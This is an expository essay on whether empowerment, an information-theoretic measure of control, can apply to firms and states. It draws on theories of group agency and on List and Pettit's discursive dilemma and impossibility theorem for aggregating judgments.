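# Group agency and whether the control of firms and states can be measured

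## What empowerment measures and what it needs from its subject

Group agency is the ability of a group of people to form its own beliefs and aims and act on them. People take this ability for granted when they say that a company decided to close a factory or that a government wants lower inflation. Philosophers and social scientists have long disagreed about whether such sentences describe something the group itself does or are only shorthand for talking about its members. Part of that disagreement is about control. If a company really acts, its actions should make some difference to what happens, and we can ask how much.

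In computer science, empowerment is a measure, in bits, of how much an agent's actions can change what happens afterwards. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in their 2005 paper *Empowerment*, with animals and robots in mind. They wanted a single quantity that any creature could use to judge which situations are good to be in, whatever its task. Sugar gives a bacterium more options, they thought, as rank does for a chimpanzee and money for a person. Whether a firm or a state can have empowerment in the same sense as a robot or a person is a separate question.

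Some researchers want AI systems to preserve or increase people's empowerment. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a way to train a language-model assistant that writes the predictable stretches of a programmer's code and leaves the design decisions to the programmer. The method does not try to infer the programmer's goals. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) design an objective for an AI system that deals with a whole population, and they build it up from the power of each person in that population. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, also calls for assistants that support human empowerment, but it uses the word in its everyday sense, not for a quantity measured in bits. In all of this work the subject is an individual person. However, AI systems also work for firms and governments, and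 anyone who builds an assistant to increase its user's control will have to decide what that means when the user is a bank or a ministry.

### From mutual information to empowerment

The measure comes from the theory of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. A sender puts a signal X into a channel, and a receiver at the other end gets a signal Y, which noise may have altered. A table of probabilities p(y|x) describes the channel completely: for each signal x that the sender might send, it gives the chance that y arrives. Mutual information is the amount that the received signal reveals, on average, about the sent one:

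I(X; Y) = Σ p(x) p(y|x) log₂ [ p(y|x) / p(y) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of x and y, and p(y) is how often y arrives overall. If what the sender does has no effect on the probability of y, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the receiver learns nothing from y. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Mutual information depends on how the sender uses the line as well as on the line. Someone who sends the same signal every time conveys nothing, however good the connection. To describe the line itself, Shannon took the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing the input, and this is the channel capacity:

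C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y)

Klyubin and his colleagues treat the agent as the sender and the world as the line. The signal that goes in is a sequence of n actions, starting at time t. The signal that comes out is the state S that results n steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

E = max over p(a) of I(Aₜⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

In the original definition, the channel runs from the agent's actions to S, the reading of its own sensor. Later work often defines S as the state of the world instead, which makes empowerment the channel capacity, in bits, from an agent's actions to later states of the world.

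### Three sets of buttons

Suppose a person can press one of four buttons, each of which always lights its own lamp. If she is equally likely to press any of them, each lamp lights a quarter of the time, every term in the sum contains log₂(1 ÷ ¼), which is 2, and the mutual information is 2 bits. If she presses them with probabilities of a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth, it falls to 1.75 bits, and if she always presses the same button, it is zero. Her empowerment is the highest of these figures, 2 bits, however she actually chooses. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject, show that whenever each action has exactly one result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach.

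If an electrician rewires the panel so that two of the four buttons light the same lamp, only three outcomes are possible, and empowerment drops to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. (Pressing all four buttons equally often would yield only 1.5 bits, since the shared lamp would light half the time. To reach the maximum, she has to press the two buttons for that lamp, taken together, as often as each of the others.) Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv point out in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper from the same year, that an agent with a hundred different actions and one perceived result has no control. Similarly, knowing that ten thousand employees can do many different things doesn't tell us how many different outcomes they can produce.

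The last panel has two buttons and two lamps, and a fault in the wiring that swaps the lamps one time in ten. MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, describes the same channel in the shape of a bad disk drive, which flips one stored bit in ten. Its capacity is 1 − H₂(0.1), where

H₂(f) = f log₂(1/f) + (1 − f) log₂(1/(1 − f))

is the uncertainty that a fault of frequency f leaves behind. For one in ten this comes to about 0.47, so the person at the panel has about 0.53 bits.

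The figure of 0.53 bits is a rate over many uses, not the chance that she gets the lamp she wants, which is 90 per cent. MacKay (2003) explains that a suitable code can send information through the faulty channel at any rate up to 0.53 bits per use with as few errors as one likes, so two faulty disk drives, if they are large enough, can store as much data reliably as one good drive. Someone who presses a button once cannot use such a code, because it spreads a message over many presses. A merger or a declaration of war is also, more or less, a single choice. For decisions like these, a fractional number of bits is better read as a score for comparing situations than as an amount of anything the decider receives.

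If the fault in the same panel swaps the lamps nine times in ten, the capacity is again 0.53 bits, and if it swaps them every time, the capacity is a full bit. A person who knows that the wiring is always backwards can control the lamps as well as if it were correct. Empowerment is lowest, at zero, when the fault swaps the lamps half the time.

### What the agent could do

Empowerment measures ability because its formula takes a maximum over patterns of action. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) stress in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that the maximising pattern is used to score a situation, not to predict anyone's conduct. A minister who signs nothing all year has the same empowerment as one who signs a decree every morning, as long as the same decrees would have the same effects whichever minister signed them.

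For a related reason, a record of what happened is not enough to measure empowerment. An airline's fares may rise and fall with its rivals' because fuel prices affect them all. The mutual information between the two sets of fares would then be high even if the airline had no influence over its rivals. Salge and colleagues therefore require the probabilities p(s|a) to come from intervention, in which someone sets the action from outside, regardless of circumstances, and observes what follows. Observational data are sufficient only if one can rule out both a common cause and any influence of the outcome on the action. An experimenter can intervene quickly and repeatedly with a robot in a laboratory, but cannot set a central bank's interest rate at random a few hundred times.

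The formula also has no term for what the agent wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to reach one, and a robot controls which part of her surroundings responds to her. Under one policy, the robot blocks every goal but lets her play with seven idle switches. She can flip one switch or none at each step, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits. Under the other policy, the robot disables the switches and she can reach whichever goal she likes with certainty. This gives only 13 distinguishable histories (any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none), or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore choose the first policy, even though it keeps her from every goal.

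They built the example to make this point, so it isn't evidence of how often real situations look like this. It does show that high empowerment doesn't guarantee that an agent can get anything it cares about. Heitzig and Potham make the same criticism of channel capacity and replace it with attainment-based power, which measures how reliably an agent would reach each of many possible goals if it pursued them. Still, leaving goals out is attractive when studying groups, because it seems to allow someone to measure a firm's control without first settling whether the firm wants anything.

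### Four things that the formula does not supply

Computing an agent's empowerment requires a set of actions that belong to the agent, a set of outcomes that count as different, a time horizon, and an assumption about how everyone else behaves. The result can change a good deal with each of these.

An agent's empowerment depends on which differences between outcomes are counted. In one of the 2005 experiments, an agent moves about a grid one cell at a time and can push a box. In five steps it can reach 61 different cells, which is 5.93 bits. This is its empowerment everywhere on the grid if the outcome leaves out the position of the box. If the box's position is included, empowerment rises as the agent gets closer to the box, to as much as 7.79 bits, even though the agent can do the same things in both versions. In the original definition, the differences that count are those the agent can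 sense. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a person who can make a particular neuron in her brain fire but never perceives the result. Their measure doesn't count this as control, though a neurosurgeon might. If states of the world replace sensor readings, whoever does the measuring has to choose which differences count. For a retailer, that person might list a few levels of annual profit or the position of every parcel in every warehouse, and the second list would allow far more bits.

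The choice of horizon also affects the score. With a horizon of one step, an agent in a tiny room with walls one step away scores the same as an agent in an open field. If the horizon is too long, the measure no longer distinguishes good positions from bad ones. Salge and colleagues give the example of a maze of a hundred cells and a horizon of a hundred steps. The agent can get from anywhere to anywhere, so every position scores log₂ 100, about 6.6 bits. The computation also grows quickly with the horizon. An agent with five possible moves has nearly ten million sequences of ten moves. The effects of closing a factory may take months to appear, and a company makes a great many moves in that time.

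Other people's behaviour affects an agent's empowerment through the probabilities p(s|a). Ruiz-Serra and colleagues fix the other party's policy and average over it, so that whatever the other party does becomes part of the channel. If the wiring of the two-lamp panel is sound but a colleague in the next room swaps the cables one time in ten, the person at the buttons has 0.53 bits, as before. She has a full bit if he leaves the cables alone, and zero if he tosses a coin each time to decide. But if he calls out the result of the toss before she presses, she can allow for the swap and has the full bit again. In the seven-switch case, too, the same person in the same surroundings had either 9 bits or 3.70 bits, depending only on the robot's policy. An agent's empowerment therefore always depends partly on its neighbours, and when several agents act at once, their figures depend on one another.

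Measuring empowerment also requires knowing which actions are the subject's. Klyubin and colleagues take as given a division of the world into the agent's sensor, its actuator (whatever it acts with) and everything else. A robot's designer knows which motors are the robot's, and a person's actions are the movements of her own body. Salge and colleagues point out that software has no body, so computing its empowerment requires a clear interface between the agent and the world as a substitute for embodiment.

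A firm has premises, a legal form and a payroll, but none of these determines which actions are the firm's, as a body does for a person. Most people would say that a firm buys steel when its purchasing manager signs the order, but does nothing when she orders a sandwich at the same desk. If every movement of every employee in working hours counts as the firm's, its empowerment includes the choice of sandwiches, but if only board resolutions count, the calculation leaves out nearly everything customers see the firm do. The inventors of the measure mention in passing that humans "and even states" strive for money, power and control. But their definition starts with an agent that already has an actuator, and identifying the actuator of a state or firm first requires an account of what makes a number of people into an agent.

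## What makes a group an agent

Many people can together bring about something that none of them could alone: a company closes a factory, strangers on a beach pull a child out of the sea, or the price of coffee doubles after a frost. Most people would say that the company acted. They might say the same of the strangers, but hardly anyone would say it of the coffee market, except as a figure of speech. Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference and where to draw the line. A string quartet, a parliament and a nation are harder to place, and a good account should apply to them too.

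### Acting together

The American philosopher John Searle described people in a park who all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. Each of them runs to stay dry and would run whether or not the others did. He then imagined the same people making the same movements as part of an outdoor ballet. Only in the ballet are they doing something together. Since the movements are identical in both cases, the difference must lie in what the people intend.

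Searle, Michael Bratman and Margaret Gilbert have given different accounts of this shared intention. For Searle, each dancer has an intention of the form "we intend", which is a state of that one person's mind but is not equivalent to any set of "I intend" intentions plus beliefs about the other dancers. Bratman uses only ordinary individual intentions. Two people paint a house together if each intends that they paint it, each intends this to come about partly through the other's intention, their detailed plans fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Gilbert thinks that acting together requires a joint commitment, which nobody can cancel alone. If two people are out for a walk together and one leaves without a word, the other has a right to complain. Fourie (2026) notes in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that Bratman's account involves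 no group mind, while Gilbert's joint commitment creates a "plural subject" distinct from the individuals who enter it. But even Gilbert's plural subject has no consciousness of its own.

Stoutland (2008), in *The Ontology of Social Agency*, objects to placing shared intentions only in the members. He argues that an agent can intend only to do something herself, so a senator can intend to vote for a bill but only the Senate can intend to pass it. Bratman's wording offers a reply, because one can apparently intend *that* something happen without doing it oneself, as a parent may intend that her children learn to swim. This reply works quite well for two people painting a house but less well for a law, since the senators who voted against it took part in the same procedure and intended that the bill fail.

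Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, argues that people can share an intention without being a group agent. In his example, people on a beach see a child in danger in the water. Each of them wants to save the child, but nobody is able or willing to do it alone. Everyone can see that a human chain would work and that enough others would join it, so they form one and save the child. The group has no organisation beyond this one plan, so nothing about the group itself determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if they had all been hiking and the child had been on a crumbling cliff. We can only guess what such helpful people might have thought of.

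A company, by contrast, has what Pettit describes as "a plan, as it were, for making plans". It has goals that outlast any one occasion, and procedures for working out how to pursue them in new circumstances. So there is a somewhat vague fact about what it would do if things were different, at least within the range its procedures can handle. Pettit calls this purposive flexibility.

The difference affects any attempt to measure control, since empowerment depends on all the actions open to an agent, not just the one it took. A company's board could have passed other resolutions under the same rules, but the bathers have no comparable set of alternatives as a group. If the group can only form the chain, its empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero bits, even though the chain saved a life. Anything else the people on the beach could have done was an option for them as individuals.

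### The functional conditions

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit state three conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for being an agent. As Pauer-Studer describes them in *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency*, an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both and act on them. These conditions are functional, so a state is a belief if it responds to evidence and guides action, whatever it consists of.

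List and Pettit illustrate them with a simple robot that sets fallen bottles and glasses upright on a table. It scans the table, registers that a bottle is on its side, and adjusts its movements to the bottle's size and distance. In bad light it may misjudge the position, and near the edge it may knock a glass to the floor, but it is still an agent because it is reliable in normal conditions. A sunflower also reliably turns to follow the sun, but Pettit does not count it as an agent because it copes with only one rather simple kind of variation.

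None of the conditions requires a single body or brain, so a group with the right organisation can meet them. Suppose a ferry company's board has adopted the aim that every route should cover its costs. Each quarter the accountants report on the routes and the board votes on whether to accept the report. Once the board accepts that the winter route loses money, this works as the company's belief, because managers plan on it whatever they privately think of the figures. Under the company's rules, the belief and the aim together lead to an instruction to cancel the winter sailings, which the port staff carry out. If a nearby bridge closes and the passengers come back, the next report will be different and the ferries will run again, even if half the board has retired by then. Pettit requires a group agent to keep updating its attitudes in this way as its personnel change.

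People have to connect a company's states to its actions, as wiring does in a robot, and Pettit stresses that they do so knowingly. Ants and bees also form groups that pursue goals in changing circumstances, and he treats a colony as something like a single agent, but each insect follows its programme without discretion. A human member must at least foresee that doing as she is told contributes to what the group does, though she need not like it or have had much choice. Someone who takes a factory job because the alternative is starvation still plays a part in the company's agency.

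Members also need something to follow. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes proposed a single spokesperson whose word would settle what the group wanted and believed. Pettit finds the model instructive but points out that one could equally describe the result as one person getting many others to carry out his wishes. Likewise, if a dominant owner's word alone settles what a firm does, a measurement of the firm's control may only measure the owner's. Hobbes also thought that a majority vote could replace the spokesperson. However, majority votes on connected questions can contradict one another (Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma), so a group that votes needs some further way to keep its judgments consistent.

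### Rules, interpretation and norms

Peter French, an American philosopher who began writing about corporate moral responsibility in the 1970s, argued that a corporation is an agent because of its internal decision structure, which consists of a chart of who answers to whom and rules for making decisions. As Fourie explains, French thought that this structure combines individuals' intentions and acts into a corporate decision, and lets us redescribe their acts as intentional acts of the corporation. On this view, a purchasing manager's order for steel is the company's act because it is within her spending limit and follows a policy that the board adopted, but an order for her own lunch is not the company's act because it doesn't meet those conditions.

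French's account therefore offers a way to pick out a company's actions, which the definition of empowerment takes as given, but it doesn't always work. If a bank's manual forbids staff to open accounts without the customer's consent, but its bonus scheme rewards them for doing so, we can't tell from the organisation chart and the manual whether opening the accounts was the bank's action. Pettit remarks that French's decision structure corresponds broadly to what he and List call a group's organisational structure. List and Pettit require more than this structure, because a group could have clear rules and still make decisions too inconsistent for any agent to act on.

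In *Groups as Agents* (2015), Deborah Tollefsen argues that a group is an agent if we can make sense of its conduct by ascribing beliefs, aims and reasons to it. On this interpretivist account, we need not find anything inside the group that resembles a belief. Suppose a drug company extends an old patent, buys a small rival and then drops the rival's most promising product. We can explain all three steps by saying that the company wants to protect its own drug, and this helps us predict a fourth. Pettit describes Tollefsen's approach as broadly congenial to his own. Its weakness is that beliefs and aims are easy to ascribe. Traders say that the market is nervous or that it wants lower interest rates, and an interpretivist has to explain why such remarks don't make the market an agent. Presumably they explain too little. Knowing that the market is nervous doesn't help us much to predict what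 it will do on another matter, whereas knowing the drug company's aim does. Formal tests of agency are meant to make this kind of judgment precise.

Pauer-Studer doubts that the functional conditions describe agents in the full sense. A hungry man believes there is food in the café round the corner, so he goes there. His hunger and belief explain his movements, but he can also ask whether his hunger is a good enough reason to go, or whether he would do better to cook at home. The robot with the bottles cannot ask such questions, so she denies that it is fully an agent or literally has beliefs and desires.

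List and Pettit do discuss groups that reflect and respond to reasons, but Pauer-Studer objects that they add this to the functional account without showing how the two are connected. She also thinks they have the order wrong, because a voting rule cannot create the agent that must already exist to judge whether the rule suits its purposes. In her view, a group agent comes into being with its constitution, in a broad sense that includes its legal form, organisation and aims. The constitution provides standards by which the group's conduct makes sense or doesn't. A university that sold its degrees to the highest bidder, for example, would fail by standards that come with being a university. These standards need not be moral, and her examples of group agents include a cartel.

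Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a similar puzzle about Pettit's theory. People are supposed to become a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group, but it is hard to see how they could do this unless they were an agent already. Shared action seems to offer a solution. The founders of a company can meet, adopt its articles and appoint directors by acting together, as the bathers did, without already being a group agent. They can also choose a voting rule before the company exists, which would answer part of Pauer-Studer's complaint.

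The thinner functional account may be enough for measuring control. Klyubin and his colleagues meant empowerment to apply to bacteria and robots, which cannot question their own reasons. Pauer-Studer's further conditions probably matter more for blaming a company than for finding out how much it can change.

### Fictions and figures of speech

Some critics think all these accounts take a manner of speaking too seriously. The nineteenth-century English jurist John Austin held that we treat a collection of people as a single subject only through a fiction that keeps discussion short. The British philosopher Anthony Quinton wrote in 1975 that ascribing beliefs or decisions to a group is an indirect way of ascribing them to its members. On his view, if we say that the working class opposes a law on trade unions, we mean that all or most workers oppose it.

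Manuel Velasquez raised the objection against French. Fourie reports that he argued that every corporate action originates in some member, and that only a being with a conscious mind literally has beliefs and intentions. On his view, a corporation has them only in an "as if" sense, meaning either that its conduct resembles a person's or that someone, such as a legislature, has declared that we are to treat it as if it had intentions.

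Pettit's main reply is that Quinton's translation fails. A group that has to keep its judgments consistent may have to hold a view that most of its members reject, and then the group's view can't be a summary of theirs. He also argues that a company can't be mistaken about its stated intention in the way a person can. When its authorised spokesperson states an intention, there is no earlier state of mind to misreport, because the statement, together with the members' readiness to act on it, makes it the company's intention. The company therefore can't excuse itself later by saying that it had misread its own mind. If it gains enough from being trustworthy, it can also give up the excuse of having changed its mind, and so make promises to other companies or to its own members.

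Stoutland mentions a case in which people relied on this distinction between a company and its head. The Minneapolis school board once appointed a company as superintendent of its schools. The company's president came to the interview, but it was clear to everyone that the company would manage the schools and he would not. (The arrangement did not last very long.)

Someone who thinks group agency is a fiction can accept all this and say that law and custom let us treat the company as having promised, and that real people then do the work. *Groups as fictional agents* (Moen 2023) argues against List and Pettit's claim that group agents are real. In another paper, Moen denies that treating groups as agents helps us predict and explain what they do, arguing that List and Pettit underestimate how strategically members act towards one another. A committee member who expects to lose on one question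 may vote against her real opinion on another, and we then need to know her aims to predict the committee's decision. According to Fourie, List thinks social scientists could not make sense of what firms, courts and states do without representing them as agents with goals. The two sides therefore disagree about which description explains more, and asking whether a company is conscious would not settle that.

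### Six groups

The bathers share an intention by both Bratman's and Searle's standards. For Gilbert they are a plural subject, and a man who let go of the chain without warning would have wronged the others. By Stoutland's criteria they are a "plural agent", which forms when people act jointly and usually ends when they have finished. On French's account they are not an agent, because they have no rules that turn their individual actions into a group decision. Pauer-Studer's account would also exclude them, because they have no constitution. An interpretivist could say that for ten minutes the group wanted to save the child, but this adds nothing to saying that each of the bathers wanted to.

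A market fails on almost every account, and its traders need not intend to do anything together. The functional account has more trouble with it than one might expect, however. After a frost in Brazil, coffee prices rise, some buyers switch to tea, and growers elsewhere plant more bushes, so it looks as if the market has registered the shortage and dealt with it. What it seems to lack is an aim. Prices adjust just as readily when the result is that poor people go hungry, and there is no outcome that the market would try to reach by other means if the usual ones failed. One could say that it aims to match supply with demand, but then it is closer to the sunflower than to the robot. Pettit's requirement of acquiescence also excludes it, since the traders take no instructions in the market's name. (A stock exchange, which has a board and can suspend trading, is a different matter.)

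Stoutland argues that when a string quartet plays, there is one action that only the quartet performs, because no single part contains the harmonies. The quartet can play Beethoven intentionally, because a patron asked for it, and wake a baby unintentionally. Theories of shared intention fit such a group very well. But four friends who meet for an evening to play Mozart are hardly more organised than the bathers. Stoutland imagines them founding the Toledo Quartet, which may outlast all four. Once the quartet has a name, bookings and a way to replace its violist, it also begins to meet French's conditions and List and Pettit's, even if the music sounds the same. A group can evidently move from shared action to group agency gradually.

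A company easily counts as an agent under French's theory and under List and Pettit's, but French built his account around corporations and List and Pettit had them in mind too, so this isn't much evidence for either theory. Pauer-Studer's and Tollefsen's accounts also count a company as an agent. Bratman's conditions fit a company worst, because a warehouse worker need not intend that the company raise its dividend, or even know that it has.

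A parliament has rules as strict as any company's, and Stoutland counts it as an agent because nobody else can pass a law. In his example, the Senate passes a budget to reduce the deficit and unintentionally raises unemployment. But the Senate's reason is hard to identify, since some senators may have voted for the budget because of the deficit and others because it paid for a bridge at home. After an election, a new majority can reverse the decision without any new evidence. On the functional account, a parliament is an agent only to the extent that its decisions are coherent enough to guide later ones, which probably varies between parliaments. For Pauer-Studer, too, much would depend on whether a parliament's conduct made sense in light of its constitution. Some parliaments may be better described as part of a state's decision procedure than as agents in their own right.

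A nation, in the sense of a people, has no decision procedure of its own, and Fourie classes nations and peoples among the contested cases. After the Second World War, several writers held the German people as such responsible for the atrocities of the war, and H. D. Lewis answered that only individuals act and answer for their actions. Virginia Held later argued that a collective with a decision procedure can be morally responsible. She also argued that, under certain conditions, even a random collection of people can be responsible for failing to do what was obviously needed or for failing to organise itself to make decisions. But blame for such a failure does not make the collection a group agent. On French's account and on List and Pettit's, a people can act as a group only through institutions such as those of a state, and Pettit counts the state as a group agent. Quinton's translation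 works badly for companies but seems about right for a nation in mourning.

### Joint effects without an agent

Whether a group is an agent does not depend on how much it can change. Depositors rushing to withdraw their savings are not a group agent, but they can bring down a bank in days, although they would all have preferred it to survive. A village chess club with a committee and a constitution can easily meet List and Pettit's conditions, even though it may be able to change very little beyond its own activities.

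Calculations of channel capacity can hide this difference. Suppose twenty traders can each buy or sell, and every pattern of trades reliably leads to a different outcome. A joint action profile is a list of what every member of a group does at one time, so the traders have 2²⁰ possible profiles, or about a million. Anyone who could choose freely among them would have 20 bits of empowerment. But each trader chooses only her own action, and the traders have no procedure for choosing a profile as a group, so the market has no control over the outcome even though the outcome depends on every trader.

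Group control is a group's own power to settle which of several outcomes occurs. The traders have none while they are unorganised, even if their trades move the price as far as a cartel's would. If they form a cartel whose members follow a rule for who buys and who sells, the cartel can have up to 20 bits of group control, although each member has the same trades available as before.

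## Group attitudes that the members do not hold

Pettit's answer to Quinton depended on groups that hold views most of their members reject. Such a view would be a group attitude, meaning a belief, judgment, aim or intention that we ascribe to the group and not merely to its members. A dictator can easily give a company views that nobody else in it shares. More surprisingly, a group of honest and consistent people can vote fairly and still arrive at a view that most of them reject.

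### Three employees and a safety guard

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, imagine a company whose employees own it. They have to decide whether to forgo a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They all agree that they should do so if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable, and not otherwise. Suppose there are three employees, with these opinions:

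| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Forgo the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Employee 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Employee 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

None of them has reasoned badly, because each doubts one premise and that is enough to reject the conclusion. But each doubts a different premise, so every premise passes by two votes to one. If the group adopts the majority view on all four questions, it accepts the three premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars first noticed this problem, called the discursive dilemma, in courts where several judges vote both on the issues in a case and on who should win.

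The company's decision depends on its decision procedure, the rule or practice that turns members' votes, judgments or orders into a group decision. Under a premise-based procedure, the employees vote on the three premises and the group accepts whatever follows. It therefore buys the guard, although every employee thinks it shouldn't. Under a conclusion-based procedure, the employees vote directly on the pay rise and keep it. To be consistent, the group then has to reject at least one premise. It can do so in seven ways, so it needs a further rule to choose among them.

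In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit also consider a procedure that gives the group the consistent set of judgments closest to its members' judgments. If we measure closeness by counting disagreements, this procedure also rejects the guard, but it doesn't settle on a reason, because the three employees' own sets of opinions tie as the closest, with four disagreements each.

Three people can answer the three premises in 512 different patterns. The premise-based procedure leads to buying the guard in 64 of them. At least two employees are against buying it in 42 of those 64, so a premise-based vote can easily go against a majority. All three are against it in only six, where each employee rejects a different premise. These counts don't measure how often the problem occurs in practice, because people who work together and discuss things don't form their opinions at random.

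### The impossibility theorem

Since majority voting on every question can fail, it is natural to look for a better rule. List and Pettit prove that there is none if we want the rule to satisfy three conditions. The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its negation. The conditions are these:

- Universal domain: the rule must work for every combination of opinions that members might have, provided that each member's own opinions are in order.
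- Anonymity: no member's opinions count for more than another's, so the result stays the same if members swap opinions.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

A set of opinions is in order if it is complete, consistent and deductively closed. It is complete if it takes a side on every question, and consistent if it never contains both a proposition and its negation. It is deductively closed if it contains every proposition under consideration that follows from the others in the set. Even when each member's opinions are in order, no rule that meets the three conditions for combining them can guarantee that the group's judgments are too.

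A group of three is enough to show why. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on how many members accept it, and that this rule is the same for every proposition. Suppose the first person accepts both P and Q, the second accepts only P, and the third accepts only Q. P, Q and the negation of "P and Q" then have two supporters each, so the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "P and Q" while rejecting P, which is also a contradiction.

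Majority voting fails by accepting all three propositions. A rule requiring unanimity would not accept any of them, or "P and Q", so the group would have no view on whether both are true. Tied votes can also cause problems in groups with an even number of members, but the example shows that the theorem doesn't depend on ties.

Real groups have to give up at least one of these requirements. They can give up universal domain if their members' opinions happen to line up. Majority voting works well if the number of members is odd and they can stand in a row so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is at one end and everyone who says no is at the other. The person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the group ends up with that person's opinions. The three employees can't form such a row, because a different pair says yes on each premise, and whichever way they stand, one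 of those pairs has the third person between them.

A group can also give up anonymity. List and Pettit suggest that many corporate bodies do this implicitly by letting directors keep the company's positions coherent whatever the shareholders think, at the risk of a shareholder revolt. Giving up completeness is less attractive. A group judging four connected propositions can ensure consistency by adopting a view only when more than three-quarters of its members share it. With three employees this means unanimity, so the company would reject the guard without having a view on the danger, the guard's effectiveness or the cost.

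List and Pettit think giving up systematicity is the most promising option. The premise-based procedure does this by letting members' votes settle the premises and deriving the conclusion from them.

### From the theorem to the group's own attitudes

The argument that groups have attitudes of their own can now be set out in steps.

1. The members of a group can disagree about connected questions in any consistent pattern.
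2. A group agent needs complete and consistent judgments on the questions it acts on, because its beliefs and aims have to guide what it does.
3. By the theorem, no procedure can guarantee such judgments for every pattern while satisfying both anonymity and systematicity.
4. Many group agents do not let one member, or a few, overrule all the others.
5. These groups must therefore give up systematicity, so on some propositions the group's judgment is not a function of the members' judgments on that same proposition.

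The last step needs more than the 2002 theorem. Systematicity requires that each group judgment depend only on the votes on that question, and that the group decide all questions in the same way. A group could give up only the second requirement. Suppose the employees decide that a single no is enough to defeat any proposal. The group then answers no to all four questions, which is consistent, and each answer still depends only on the votes on that question. However, one doubter could now commit the company to the view that the danger isn't serious. Later theorems show that this option disappears when the questions are connected in richer ways, leaving only dictatorships and rules that can override a unanimous vote. The conclusion therefore holds for groups with a rich enough set of questions.

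In the table, all three employees vote against the guard, but the company buys it under the premise-based procedure. If all three had thought the danger trivial, they would also have voted against the guard, and the company wouldn't have bought it. The votes on the guard are the same in both cases, so they can't determine the group's judgment.

The votes on the premises do determine it, and for that reason supervenience survives. The group level supervenes on the individual level if it cannot differ without some difference among individuals. A second company with exactly the same opinions and a conclusion-based procedure would keep the pay rise, but its employees would have to differ from those of the first company in some other respect, such as which procedure they accept and follow. Anyone who knows all the members' opinions and how they make decisions can work out what the group thinks.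 Several opponents of List and Pettit emphasise this, and List and Pettit accept it. (Since 64 patterns of votes lead to the same purchase, the decision is also multiply realisable, which is important for the question of how best to explain it.)

### Groups that do not fit the conditions

The theorem concerns an idealised group, and some real groups are quite different. The International Accounting Standards Board writes accounting rules that more than a hundred countries have adopted. Two people picked its first fourteen members, and they looked for broadly like-minded colleagues, so the board was never likely to have the full range of disagreement that universal domain allows. It later split over fair value accounting, which values assets at what they would sell for today. The supporters of fair value had forceful personalities and came to dominate the discussions. Some members also wrote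 parts of the drafts the board would vote on, although this was the staff's job. Some members therefore had more influence than others, which fits poorly with anonymity.

List and Pettit defend universal domain by arguing that a procedure is hardly satisfactory if it works only when members happen to have the right opinions. In *Group Agency* they add that disagreement persists even among experts with no conflicts of interest. This is a good reason to want a robust procedure, but it doesn't show how many groups face the dilemma. Majority voting may be safe for a board that splits into two camps along a single line, so the argument probably applies to fewer groups than its general wording suggests.

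The same organisation's predecessor also broke systematicity. In the 1990s the international body of stock-market regulators was pressing it to finish a set of core standards within three years. It avoided debating a difficult standard on financial instruments by adopting a near word-for-word copy of an American one. Members voted for the text because they wanted the organisation to survive, whatever they thought of the individual clauses. The group's position on each clause was therefore not a function of their opinions on that clause, but anyone who knew about the deadline could explain it from the members' motives. So a group can easily hold views that don't match its members' opinions on each question, even when facts about the members are enough to explain those views.

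### Whether groups must be consistent

If group agents don't need consistent judgments, the theorem gives no reason to stop using majority voting for every question. We could accept that the group would sometimes contradict itself. Sugden (2012), in *Must Group Agents Be Rational?*, raises the question of rationality about List and Pettit's theory and notes that the aggregation of judgments is central to it.

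List and Pettit give practical reasons for requiring a group's attitudes to be consistent. They imagine a political party whose members vote by majority in January to promise lower taxes, and in June to promise higher defence spending. In September the party has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. A majority may well oppose that too, even if no member holds all three positions. If the party wins the election, it can't keep all three unless it borrows, so it will have to abandon at least one. They also point out that groups often have to justify their decisions to their own members or to outsiders, and it is hard to justify a decision that contradicts the group's stated reasons.

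However, a group can tolerate a good deal of inconsistency before it stops functioning. The accounting board went on setting standards after publishing some with conflicting definitions of a liability. The three employees could keep their pay rise without settling which premise they reject, and would get into difficulty only when a later decision depended on that premise, such as whether to warn new staff about the danger. A tradition in social theory, associated with Friedrich Hayek among others, judges institutions by how well their rules work in their surroundings rather than by whether their views are consistent. A group agent seems to need only enough consistency to carry out its plans, which is less than the theorem requires. Even this weaker requirement gives many groups a reason to correct some of their majority votes, and one corrected vote is enough for a group to hold a view that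 its members reject.

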